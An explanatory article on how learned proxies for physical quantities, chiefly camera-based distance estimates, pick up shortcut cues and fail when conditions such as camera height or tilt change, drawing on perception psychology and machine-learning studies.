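# Reliability of learned proxies for physical quantities when the training environment changes

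## What is a learned proxy for a physical quantity, and what can change around it?

A learned proxy for a physical quantity is an input feature, or a combination of features, that a trained model uses in place of the quantity itself. The quantity can be anything an instrument can measure, such as distance, temperature, mass or gas concentration. Proxies are common because the input seldom contains the quantity. For example, a photograph records patterns of light and dark but no distances, so a model has to estimate distance from those patterns.

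For example, a single driver-assistance camera behind a windscreen can estimate the distance to the car in front from how low that car sits in the image. On a level road, the horizon stays at one height in the image, and the car's tyres touch the road further below it the nearer the car is. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explain how to find the line where the back of the lead car meets the road and convert its position into metres. The conversion assumes a flat road and uses the camera's height above it, which someone measures once at calibration. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, had already installed this sort of cruise control on a test vehicle and driven it over thousands of miles of highway.

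Engineers wrote that rule by hand, so they could list its weak points in the patent application: errors in locating the bottom of the lead car or the horizon, and roads that are not flat. A neural network can learn much the same rule without anyone having written it. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found that MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from single road images, relied mainly on the vertical position of obstacles. The learned rule also assumes flat ground and a known camera position, but nobody had listed those assumptions.

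### How fitting produces a proxy

A cue is any feature of the input that carries information about the quantity. To turn cues into estimates, engineers pair each input with a reference measurement, which is a value of the quantity from an instrument they trust independently of the model. For distance, the instrument might be a lidar, which emits light and times its return. MonoDepth had a less direct reference, since it learned from pairs of images taken by two cameras. Training then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its average error against the reference measurements.

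The simplest average of this kind is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the estimate and the true value, in the quantity's own unit. Suppose three cars are 20, 40 and 60 metres away and the model estimates 22, 37 and 61. The errors are +2, −3 and +1 metres. Ignoring the signs, the mean absolute error is (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2 metres.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity from a single cue. For each value of the cue, the estimate with the lowest mean absolute error is the median of the reference measurements for the training pictures with that value. A perfectly fitted proxy therefore records which measurements usually accompanied each cue value in the training data, but not why. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about training on average error in general. The procedure doesn't factor in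 whether an attribute is misleading, so a model will rely on one that correlates strongly with the answer and is easy to learn.

In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, for example, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use photographs from 47 fixed webcams to estimate outdoor air temperature, with 64,945 photographs for training. A model could learn to recognise each camera's view and predict the usual temperature there. Wherever this worked, its error would be as low as if it had used frost or haze. The camera's location is a confounder, a variable that influences both the cue (the view) and the quantity (the temperature).

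Each camera site is also an environment, meaning a set of conditions, such as place, time, instrument or population, under which someone collects data. A correlation can hold in one environment and fail in another. Ye and colleagues describe a spurious correlation both as one that does not imply causation and as one that tends to change when real-world data shift. For measurement, it matters most whether the correlation lasts, so the useful definition is a correlation between cue and quantity that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that the model has learned to use. Every large data set contains spurious correlations, but they do no harm to a model that doesn't use them.

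### Cue validity and cue reliance

Psychologists distinguished cue validity from cue reliance long before neural networks existed. Cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with the quantity being estimated in a given environment, and one can measure it without a model. Cue reliance is how strongly the model's estimate changes when only that cue changes.

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, held that people never perceive a distance or a size directly but infer it from imperfect cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) presents his model as a diagram with the quantity on the left, the person's judgment on the right and a row of cues between them. Lines spread from the quantity to the cues and converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens. The lines on the left represent the validity of each cue, and those on the right represent how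 the person uses it. Accuracy is the correlation between the quantity and the judgment, and it depends on both the validity of the cues and the person's use of them. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the idea of the lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, and the experiments and quantification to Brunswik.

Brunswik usually called the left-hand side "ecological validity", a phrase that many psychologists now use for whether laboratory findings carry over to ordinary life. He also used the shorter term "cue validity", which appears in the title of a paper by Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*. They classified 892 pairs of parallel lines in film stills and found that lines close together have a weak tendency to bound a single solid object. The study required only measurements of the pictures, so it did not need a perceiver.

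Height in the picture was among the first distance cues to be measured this way. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports work by Stanford Seidner, who picked random points in magazine photographs and correlated their height in the picture with their real distance. The correlation was about 0.6 on 75 instances from 12 pictures, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Seidner then used 30 photographs from one person's daily routine, with distances measured on the spot, and got 0.41 from 300 pairs of points, or 0.21 once he left out points in the sky. Some of the drop may be noise, since Brunswik called the first sample small and possibly biased. Even so, the correlation clearly depends on which scenes and points are included, and Brunswik expected validities to change "from one habitat to another". A recent count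 also found that lower objects tend to be closer. In the real photographs that *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws on, the lower of two objects is the closer one in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear vertical separation, so always picking the lower object would be wrong in nearly a quarter of those pairs.

Finding out whether a given model uses the cue requires an intervention. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into road images and changed their position, their size, or both. When only position changed, MonoDepth's estimates still followed the intended distance, though they were slightly too long and more scattered. When only size changed, the estimates did not change, even though size should be a valid cue on those roads because cars are all roughly the same size. A model can therefore ignore a highly valid cue. Brunswik had allowed for this in people, and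 also for the reverse, where a cue influences judgment more than its validity warrants. He thought that a well-adjusted organism's ranking of cues by use should match their ranking by validity. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) offers one way to test whether trained models meet that standard. It compares a model's accuracy on scenes where apparent size agrees with true depth and scenes where the two conflict, and treats a large gap as a sign that the model is using size as a proxy.

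### Three ways for conditions to change

Brunswik's original diagram included "stray causes", which are influences on the cue other than the quantity itself. When the cue is height in the picture, these include the camera's height and tilt and the slope of the road. As long as they vary as they did in training, they only add scatter. A lasting change in them is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference in statistics between the training data and the data encountered in use.

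Write X for the cue and Y for the quantity. Their joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination occurs, splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of the quantity's values for a given cue value, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of cue values that a given value of the quantity produces. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, derives three kinds of shift by letting one factor change while the other factor in the pair stays fixed.

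| Shift | Usual names | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | covariate shift | how often each cue value occurs | which quantity values go with a given cue value |
| Change in which quantity values are common | label shift, prior probability shift | how often each quantity value occurs | which cue values a given quantity produces |
| Relation shift | concept shift, concept drift | which quantity values go with a given cue value | how often each cue value occurs |

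An invented example shows the differences. A car has a camera 1.2 metres above the road and tilts slightly on its suspension. A tilt of about half a degree is enough for the same image row, row R, to show the tyres of a car 30 metres away at one moment and those of a car 40 metres away at another. Suppose a car at either distance appears in row R half the time. The training data come from a city, with 800 cars at 30 metres and 200 at 40 metres, so row R contains 400 cars at 30 metres and 100 at 40 metres. The estimate that minimises mean absolute error for the row is 30 metres, which gives an error of 2 metres.

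Suppose a software update now sends the proxy every car low in the picture but only some of those higher up, so that row R makes up a larger share of the cases. This is an input shift. Four in five of the cars in row R are still at 30 metres, and 30 metres is still the best estimate. The average error over all rows may rise or fall, since some rows are harder than others, but no entry in the proxy's table has become wrong. If the new conditions bring up rows in which no training car appeared, however, the model will still return a number, but nothing in the training data supports it. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that P(Y | X) is not well defined for cue values that had zero probability in training, so one cannot calculate whether the relation has shifted there.

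Next, suppose the car moves from the city to a motorway, where drivers keep longer gaps: 200 cars at 30 metres and 800 at 40. The camera and the nodding are the same, but row R now holds 100 cars at 30 metres and 400 at 40. The old estimate of 30 metres has a mean absolute error of 8 metres instead of 2, and the best estimate would be 40. The error grows only because the cue is ambiguous. If row R always meant 30 metres, extra cars at 40 would not affect the estimate. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate shift and prior probability shift subtle, and this example shows why. With an exact cue, a change in traffic leaves the proxy intact whichever name the shift is given, but with an ambiguous cue it changes P(Y | X). Cues are usually ambiguous, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) includes this in its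 theory by letting the answer vary at a fixed input, because hidden confounders and noisy labels are common in practice.

In the last case, the camera moves to a lorry, 2.4 metres above the road. The distance that goes with a given image position grows in proportion to camera height, so the cars in row R now stand at 60 and 80 metres. The model still estimates 30 metres, which is at least 30 metres too short for every car. This is a relation shift, and it makes a proxy less accurate however well the engineers fitted it. More pictures from the old car would not help, because the model already reproduces the old relation perfectly and that relation no longer holds. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because a supervised model estimates P(Y | X), the relation that has changed.

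Real changes usually combine the kinds shown in the table. From the lorry, every car also appears lower in the picture, so how often each cue value occurs changes along with what it means.

### Errors with a size and a direction

Most research on spurious correlations concerns classification, where the answer is a category and is either right or wrong. A distance estimate can be wrong by 1 metre or by 30, and it can be too long or too short. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on a toy problem, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One task was to name the digit, and the other was to estimate the angle of a rotated "2". In both tasks, each of three colours was tied to its own part of the answer range, and the training distribution for each colour was the same across tasks. When the test images broke the pairing of colour and answer, the errors in naming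 the digit were nearly all-or-nothing, while the errors in the angle grew smoothly the further the true angle lay from the usual range for that colour. A proxy for a quantity can therefore get worse gradually, with no clear point of failure.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the model that learned with its camera at 1.2 metres is used with the camera at 1 metre, every distance estimate is a fifth too long, so cars at 10, 30 and 50 metres are estimated to be at 12, 36 and 60. These errors grow with distance and all have the same sign, so they do not cancel when averaged over many cars, unlike the +2, −3 and +1 in the earlier example. Mean absolute error ignores sign, so detecting this bias requires averaging the signed errors as well.

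For a collision alarm, the sign of the error matters most. If the distance estimate is 10 metres too high, an alarm set for 60 metres would sound when the car ahead is 50 metres away. With the gap closing at 20 metres per second, the driver would lose half a second of warning. Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study, according to which an extra half second of warning would prevent about 60 percent of rear-end collisions. An equal error in the other direction would only make the alarm sound early.

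## Why does a model learn one cue rather than another?

When several cues correlate with a quantity, fitting gives each one a weight that depends on how much it lowers the average error on the training data. A linear example with two cues shows how this works and what happens when one cue stops tracking the quantity.

Let Y be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Cue A is Y plus random noise of variance 1, and cue B is Y plus random noise of variance 0.25. The two noises are independent of each other and of Y. B is the more valid cue, since its correlation with Y is 0.89, against 0.71 for A. The model's estimate is aA + bB, and training picks the weights a and b that minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared difference between estimate and true value. (Squared errors make the algebra easier than absolute ones.)

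If N_A and N_B are the two noises, the error of a single estimate is (a + b − 1)Y + aN_A + bN_B. The three terms are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{MSE} = (a+b-1)^2 + a^2 + 0.25\,b^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so a = 1 − a − b and b/4 = 1 − a − b. Therefore b = 4a, which gives a = 1/6 and b = 2/3. The error is then 1/36 + 1/36 + 4/36 = 1/6, or about 0.17.

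With A alone, the error is (a − 1)² + a², which has a minimum of 0.5 at a = 1/2. With B alone, the best weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.2. Dropping B would therefore triple the error on the training data, while dropping A would increase it only slightly.

Now suppose that B keeps its spread (a variance of 1.25) but loses its link to Y. The model still applies the old weights, so its error is (1/6 − 1)Y + N_A/6 + 2B/3, and the mean squared error is

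$$\tfrac{25}{36} + \tfrac{1}{36} + \tfrac{4}{9}\times 1.25 = \tfrac{46}{36} \approx 1.28$$

Always guessing the mean would give a mean squared error of 1.0, the variance of Y, so the model now does worse than it would with no cues. A model that used only A would still have an error of 0.5. If Y were a distance with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the first model's typical (root mean square) error would rise from about 4 metres to about 11, while the error of the model that used only A would stay at about 7.

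The training data don't show which cue will still track the physical quantity after the environment changes. A cue that then tracks it less closely can still be worth keeping, up to the point where using it is no better than ignoring it.

### Cues that add no information

In this example B carries information that A lacks, so using B improves the model's predictions while the link lasts. Models also use cues that add no information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses the case where the quantity depends only on a core cue, and a spurious cue correlates with the quantity only through the core one. Ordinary linear regression with enough data gives the spurious cue zero weight on average. The average is no longer zero when engineers add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and often lowers the error on new data.

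Suppose cue A equals the quantity Y exactly, and cue B has the same variance as A and a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the error is zero. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. If B's spread were three times as large, a change of one standard deviation in B would move the estimate by 0.30 instead of 0.225, because a larger signal needs a smaller weight, and so incurs a smaller penalty, for the same effect on the estimate.

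Engineers normally choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data from the training environment. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this penalty lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious cue, and relies on it more as the penalty increases. So tuning the penalty for accuracy in the training environment also pushes the model towards the spurious cue. They found that two-layer neural networks relied on the spurious cue even with almost no explicit penalty. They explained this using a simplified network with far more parameters than training examples, which they showed behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty.

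### Simplicity bias

Robert Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 for the tendency of deep networks to exploit surface regularities instead of learning the structure of the intended task. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts this history and credits Harshay Shah and colleagues with tracing shortcut learning to simplicity bias that same year. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find the simplest function that fits the data, so when a simple cue and a complicated one both fit, the network usually learns the simple one.

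"Simple" needs a measurable definition. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer in training (close to what Brunswik called cue validity), from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data sets with two cues for a two-way classification. The core cue alone gave the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue was never more predictive than that. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by up to 64 relative to the core cue's. Because some use of a correlated cue is statistically optimal, they compared each trained network with the optimal classifier and counted only the excess use as bias.

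When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers, while purely linear models showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. Availability might also explain why MonoDepth used the vertical position of cars and ignored their apparent size, but pasting cars into images shows only which cue the network relies on, not why.

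Size in the image is one form of availability, and variance across the data set is a related one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. It tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the colour matched the label 90% of the time. The two directions of greatest variance in the raw images captured mainly colour.

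Availability also depends on the learner. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) had the language model RoBERTa classify sentences that fitted a simple grammatical rule and a simple surface rule equally well. It concluded that pretraining, the general training a model receives before its specific task, can teach a model to favour the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, with a newer method called Muon on digit images that contain a spurious pixel. Gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at once. A bias towards dominant features can therefore help or harm a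 model, depending on which cue dominates.

### How often the training data separate the cues

An example in which two cues agree gives no evidence about which one the model should follow. Only the examples in which they conflict do, and these may be rare. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines their rarity with the strength of the cues in a single condition. Let β_c be the strength of a core cue that always matches the label, β_s the strength of a spurious cue, and α the share of training examples in which the spurious cue matches the label. The spurious cue dominates learning when

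$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

If the cues conflict in 5% of examples (α = 0.95), the spurious cue needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core cue. If they conflict in 25%, it needs to be twice as strong. In a toy data set, a linear model's behaviour on the conflicting examples changed at the predicted threshold. The threshold may well be different in deeper networks, because Hermann and colleagues found an extra bias in them that linear models lack.

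Rare examples that conflict with a shortcut can still have a large effect later in training. Once a network has learned the shortcut, its errors on the examples that agree with it shrink towards zero, and so do the corrections those examples produce, while the conflicting examples keep producing large corrections. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) found that the conflicting minority in a heavily imbalanced data set produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much training signal as the majority. In sufficiently capable networks, this stronger signal was accompanied by an eventual move away from the shortcut. Some one-layer networks never moved away from it, and the two groups of examples kept pulling their parameters in nearly opposite directions until training ended.

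The size of the training steps affects which cue a model learns. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that networks trained with larger steps relied less on spurious cues across many data sets, including some where the cues disagreed in only 2.5% of the training examples. They attribute this partly to the confident mistakes that such networks make on examples where the cues disagree.

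### Correlation, use and failure

A model trained on data with a spurious correlation may not use the spurious cue, and a model that does use it may not fail. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out exactly when a very small model uses the cue and when it fails. The answer Y and the two cues, Z and S, are each either +1 or −1. The stable cue Z has the same correlation γ with Y in every environment. The unstable cue S has a correlation with Y that averages ρ_train in training and is ρ_use in the environment where someone uses the model. A cue with correlation γ matches the answer in a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of cases. The classifier adds the two cues using weights fitted under a ridge penalty.

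| In training | In use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Z is perfect (γ = 1), ρ_train is between 0 and 1 | any ρ_use | S gets some weight, but the classifier makes no errors |
| Z is noisy, ρ_train is positive but below γ | any ρ_use | The classifier follows Z, with the same error rate everywhere |
| ρ_train is above γ | ρ_use is at least γ | The classifier follows S and does at least as well as Z would |
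| ρ_train is above γ | ρ_use is between 0 and γ | The classifier follows S and does worse than Z would |
| ρ_train is above γ | ρ_use is negative | The classifier follows S and does worse than guessing |

Li's numerical check used γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so Z was right in 77.5% of training cases and S in 90%. With enough data, the classifier follows S. If ρ_use is 0.70, S is still right 85% of the time, so following it is better than following Z. If ρ_use is −0.30, the same classifier is wrong 65% of the time. The training data and learned weights are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which outcome to expect.

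Li presents the simulations as checks on the theorems and does not claim that they describe real systems. They also concern classification, which limits how far they apply to measurement. When two cues of this kind disagree, the classifier's output follows one of them, and a small weight on the other does not change it. In a numerical estimate, such as a distance or a temperature, any weight on a broken cue adds error, so the harmless case in the table's first row has no counterpart. In the earlier ridge example, A matched Y perfectly and B received a weight of 0.225. The mean squared error was about 0.015 with both cues working, and it rises to about 0.126 if B loses its link to Y, even though A is still perfect.

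### Contests between features

The most systematic comparison of competing cues is a 2026 set of experiments on text. The researchers chose 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing computer code, using only capital letters or stating falsehoods. They paired the features and trained a classifier on data in which the two always went together. For example, every passage in one class was Spanish code and every passage in the other was English prose. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where it had to follow either the language or the presence of code, and it followed the language. They ran 1,326 such tests, two for each of the 663 workable pairs, because the features in a pair can be matched up in two ways.

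The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers either fine-tuned it, which adjusts all of its parameters, or trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. They gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how decisively one feature would beat the other. Scores fitted with one pair left out predicted that pair's winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning.

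Features that mark the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters by digits, were among the strongest, while falsehood and harmful advice were among the weakest. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it shifted the model's average activations. This shift resembles the amplification that Hermann and colleagues varied. The match was much looser for fine-tuning, where a single planted string of random characters, for example, could have more influence than its effect on the average activations would suggest.

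The researchers also added passages in which the features conflicted, labelled by the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these passages, not their fraction of the data. In a related test, they added a whole third combination of features, such as Spanish prose, and kept the fourth for testing. Training then recovered the weaker feature in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other.

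These results come only from two-way classifications of text, so they are not direct evidence about distances or temperatures. Scores from pairs of features did not fully predict the results when six features were present at once. For some pairs, the feature a model learned depended on which values went together. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but with the pairing reversed it learned confidence. Language models wrote most of the passages, and AI tools did much of the experimental work without a detailed code review. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that the overall account is right, and a better-than-even chance that at least one conclusion is wrong.

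### Predicting which cue will win

Someone who can list the candidate cues can make some predictions before training the final model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. A rule based on one cue has a fixed cost, the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and a running cost for every example that the rule predicts imperfectly. With N training examples, the total is

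$$\text{cost} = \text{bits for the rule} + N \times \text{extra bits per example}$$

Suppose that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per example. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total up to 2,500 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer beyond that. These figures are invented, but Marty and colleagues estimated real ones for networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. To estimate the bits for each cue, they scrambled all the others and measured how quickly a network learned from the one that remained, treating a cue as simple if it took few examples to learn. Across their configurations, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the data set sizes at which trained networks changed their dominant cue.

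The theory also predicts when more data will make a model less robust. Some of the images carried a watermark drawn from a set of patterns specific to their environment. The watermarks were highly predictive but hard to learn, since the network had to memorise many patterns. With moderate amounts of data the networks used the digit's shape, but with more data they used the watermarks, which may fail in a new environment. A model that recognised each of 47 webcams and recalled its usual temperature would be using the same kind of cue. If that model performed poorly at a new site, collecting more photographs from the old sites could make it rely on the cue more.

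Marty and colleagues note that their theory treats cues as separate and predicts a sudden switch between them, whereas real networks shift gradually and may blend several cues. Their method also requires varying each cue on its own, which is easy with coloured digits but hard with road scenes, where scrambling how high cars appear in the picture also disturbs their size. For language models, a simpler forecast may be enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Charles Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence from how easily one can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain.

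For distance from a single image, these results suggest that a model tends to learn a cue that is prominent in the input, takes few examples to learn and rarely conflicts with the true distance in training. The choice is easiest to predict when one cue leads on all three counts, and much harder when the cues are closely matched. In the text experiments, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two evenly matched features the model learned. This is called underspecification, where several models fit the training data equally well. In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on such pairs, the final model used neither feature and gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

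## What happens to a learned distance estimate when the camera moves?

The two main cues to a car's distance in a road image are how far below the horizon its tyres touch the road and how large it looks. Each cue gives a distance only when combined with facts about the camera or the car, which a learned proxy absorbs from its training data.

Take a camera at height H above a flat road, pointing straight ahead, and a car at distance Z. The line of sight from the camera to the foot of the car drops H metres over Z metres. In the image, the same line ends y pixels below the horizon. The focal length f is the distance from the lens to the image plane, here in pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so y/f = H/Z, and therefore

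$$Z = \frac{f\,H}{y}$$

The same argument works for size. If the car is S metres wide and takes up s pixels, then s/f = S/Z, and

$$Z = \frac{f\,S}{s}$$

The position formula works for an object of any size that stands on the road, but it needs the camera's height and the image row of the horizon, which depends on the camera's tilt. The size formula needs neither, but it needs the object's true size. Both need the focal length. If someone fits a lens with twice the focal length, both formulas, still using the old value, give half the true distance and continue to agree. A change in height or tilt mainly affects the position formula, so the two estimates disagree, and that disagreement could be used to detect the change.

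### The error for a car at 20 metres

If the camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and a height of 1.5 metres, a proxy that has learned the position cue from it in effect estimates distance by dividing 1,080 (720 × 1.5) by the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the tyres meet the ground. For a car 20 metres away, that point is 54 pixels below the horizon, so the proxy correctly estimates 20 metres (1,080/54).

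If the camera is raised by 0.76 metres, roughly the difference in camera height between a car and a truck, the same car touches the ground 720 × 2.26/20 = 81.4 pixels below the horizon. The proxy still divides 1,080 by that number, which gives 13.3 metres. The car's width in pixels hardly changes, so a proxy based on size would still give about 20 metres.

Tilting the camera down by one degree without changing its height moves everything in the image up by about 12.6 pixels (720 × tan 1°). The tyres of a car at 20 metres then appear only 41.4 pixels below the row where the horizon used to be, and the proxy gives a distance of about 26 metres. For a car at 50 metres, the gap below that row shrinks from 21.6 pixels to 9, and the proxy gives about 120 metres.

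| Change to the camera | Reading for a car at 20 m | Reading for a car at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 50 m |
| 0.76 m higher | 13.3 m | 33.2 m |
| 0.70 m lower | 37.5 m | 93.8 m |
| Tilted down by 1° | 26 m | 120 m |
| Tilted up by 1° | 16.2 m | 31.6 m |

All four changes are relation shifts. A change in height multiplies every distance by the same factor. A change in tilt causes larger errors the further away the car is. With a downward tilt of one degree, a car beyond about 86 metres would appear above the old horizon, where the formula gives no sensible answer.

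### How much of the tilt a network corrects

A network can do better than this arithmetic if it estimates the camera's tilt from the image, for instance from the horizon or the point where the edges of the road converge. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth does this.

Van Dijk and de Croon's test with pasted cars had already shown that the network's distance estimate changed with a car's position but not with its size alone, even when the size implied three times the original distance. In the published version of the study, they found that all four networks they tested ignored apparent size in favour of vertical position. A later post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, reproduced the MonoDepth results.

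To test the effect of camera tilt, Van Dijk and de Croon first used the variation already in KITTI, a standard collection of road images taken from a moving car. The car's suspension and slopes in the road shift the horizon by up to about 10 pixels either way, or 0.8 of a degree at a focal length of 720 pixels. They located the true horizon with lidar, then fitted a line to the network's depth estimates for the road surface and extended it to infinite distance to find the horizon those estimates implied. The implied horizon would move one pixel for every pixel of true movement, a coefficient of 1, if the network fully corrected for tilt, and the coefficient would be 0 if it did not correct for tilt at all. The measured coefficient was 0.60.

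Errors in the lidar measurement could have lowered that figure, because noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The second experiment avoided this problem by using shifts whose size was known exactly. Each image was cropped at different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which imitates a tilt of two to three degrees. The coefficient was 0.71, so the network still missed more than a quarter of the tilt.

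In the example, a correction of 71% leaves about 3.6 of the 12.6 pixels uncorrected. If the network measures a car's position from its own implied horizon, it would place the car at 20 metres at 21.5 metres and the car at 50 metres at about 60. These estimates are far better than the 26 and 120 metres it would give with no correction, but an error of 10 metres from a one-degree tilt is still serious. In the experiments, the network's distance estimates for cars and other obstacles did shift with the tilt. The network also underestimated sideways rotation of the camera.

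The position cue is also fragile because it depends on finding where the object touches the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge or a dog onto the road, the depth map showed empty road in its place. Both objects were detected once a dark shadow was added underneath, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. For cars, the bottom and side edges alone produced almost the full shape. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so the network could do well in training without learning to handle objects that lack one.

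### A detector at the wrong height

Cropping an image can imitate a camera's tilt but not a change in its height, because raising the camera moves near objects further down the image than distant ones. Testing the effect of height requires images of the same scenes from several heights, which a simulator can supply. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to render scenes from heights ranging from a small delivery robot's to a truck's.

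GUP Net is a network that finds cars in a single image and puts a three-dimensional box around each. It was trained on 25,000 images taken from car height in one simulated town and tested on 5,000 images from another. The score, average precision, combines how many of the cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection is correct only if its box and the true box share at least 70% of their combined volume. Depth error here is the signed average.

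| Camera height relative to training | Score | Mean depth error | Score of a detector trained at that height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5% | +0.53 m | 71.0% |
| Same | 53.8% | +0.03 m | 53.8% |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2% | −0.63 m | 62.3% |

The score falls because the camera height in use differs from the height in training, not because the new viewpoints are harder. In the last column, a detector trained at the lower or higher position scores better there than the original detector does at car height, a result Kumar and colleagues could not fully explain. The score of a second detector, DEVIANT, fell just as far, from 50.2% to 8.6% and 6.3%.

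The depth errors have the signs that the position formula predicts, but not the sizes. Estimates are too long from a lower camera and too short from a higher one. The simulated camera setup imitates that of nuScenes, a real driving data set whose camera is 1.51 metres above the ground, so the arithmetic for a 1.5-metre camera should roughly apply. For a car at 20 metres, that arithmetic gives errors of +17.5 metres from the lower camera and −6.7 metres from the higher one. A pure position cue would produce an error as small as −0.63 metres only if the car were less than 2 metres away.

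Averaging cannot explain the gap, because a detector that used only position would make errors of the same sign at any given camera height, and these would not cancel. The average leaves out cars that the detector missed or outlined badly, but these omissions are unlikely to hide errors ten times as large. It is more likely that GUP Net relies only partly on the old camera height and also uses other cues, such as size, or signs in the picture that the camera has moved. Van Dijk and de Croon's finding that four networks ignored size may therefore not hold for this detector.

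Kumar and colleagues explain the negative trend with a simplified model in which the estimated distance falls linearly as the car moves down the image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves a car at distance Z down by fΔH/Z pixels, so the estimate becomes too short. The model predicts the correct direction of the error but again overestimates its size. For example, a car at 20 metres moves down 27 rows, and if the estimate falls by 60 metres over 200 rows, this shift lowers it by about 8 metres.

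Mean errors of only about half a metre are too small on their own to explain the collapse in the score. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is seen from behind, and its predicted box is 0.63 metres too near but otherwise perfect. The predicted and true boxes share 3.87 metres of a combined 5.13, or 75%, so the detection still counts as correct. The individual errors must therefore vary widely around their mean, or the boxes must be wrong in other ways as well.

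In Kumar and colleagues' breakdown, depth was the largest single problem but not the only one. Replacing each estimated depth with the true one raised the score from 9.5% to 34.8% at the lower camera height and from 7.2% to 39.0% at the higher one, more than correcting any other single coordinate did. When they also corrected the sideways and vertical positions, the scores rose to 65.4% and 80.7%. The mean depth error alone therefore badly understates how unreliable the detector had become.

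### Does geometry with the correct height solve the problem?

An obvious fix is to give the position formula the new camera height. Kumar and colleagues built a version of the detector that does this, but it still made errors, now in the opposite direction. Its distances were on average 0.80 metres too short from the lower camera and 0.55 metres too long from the higher one.

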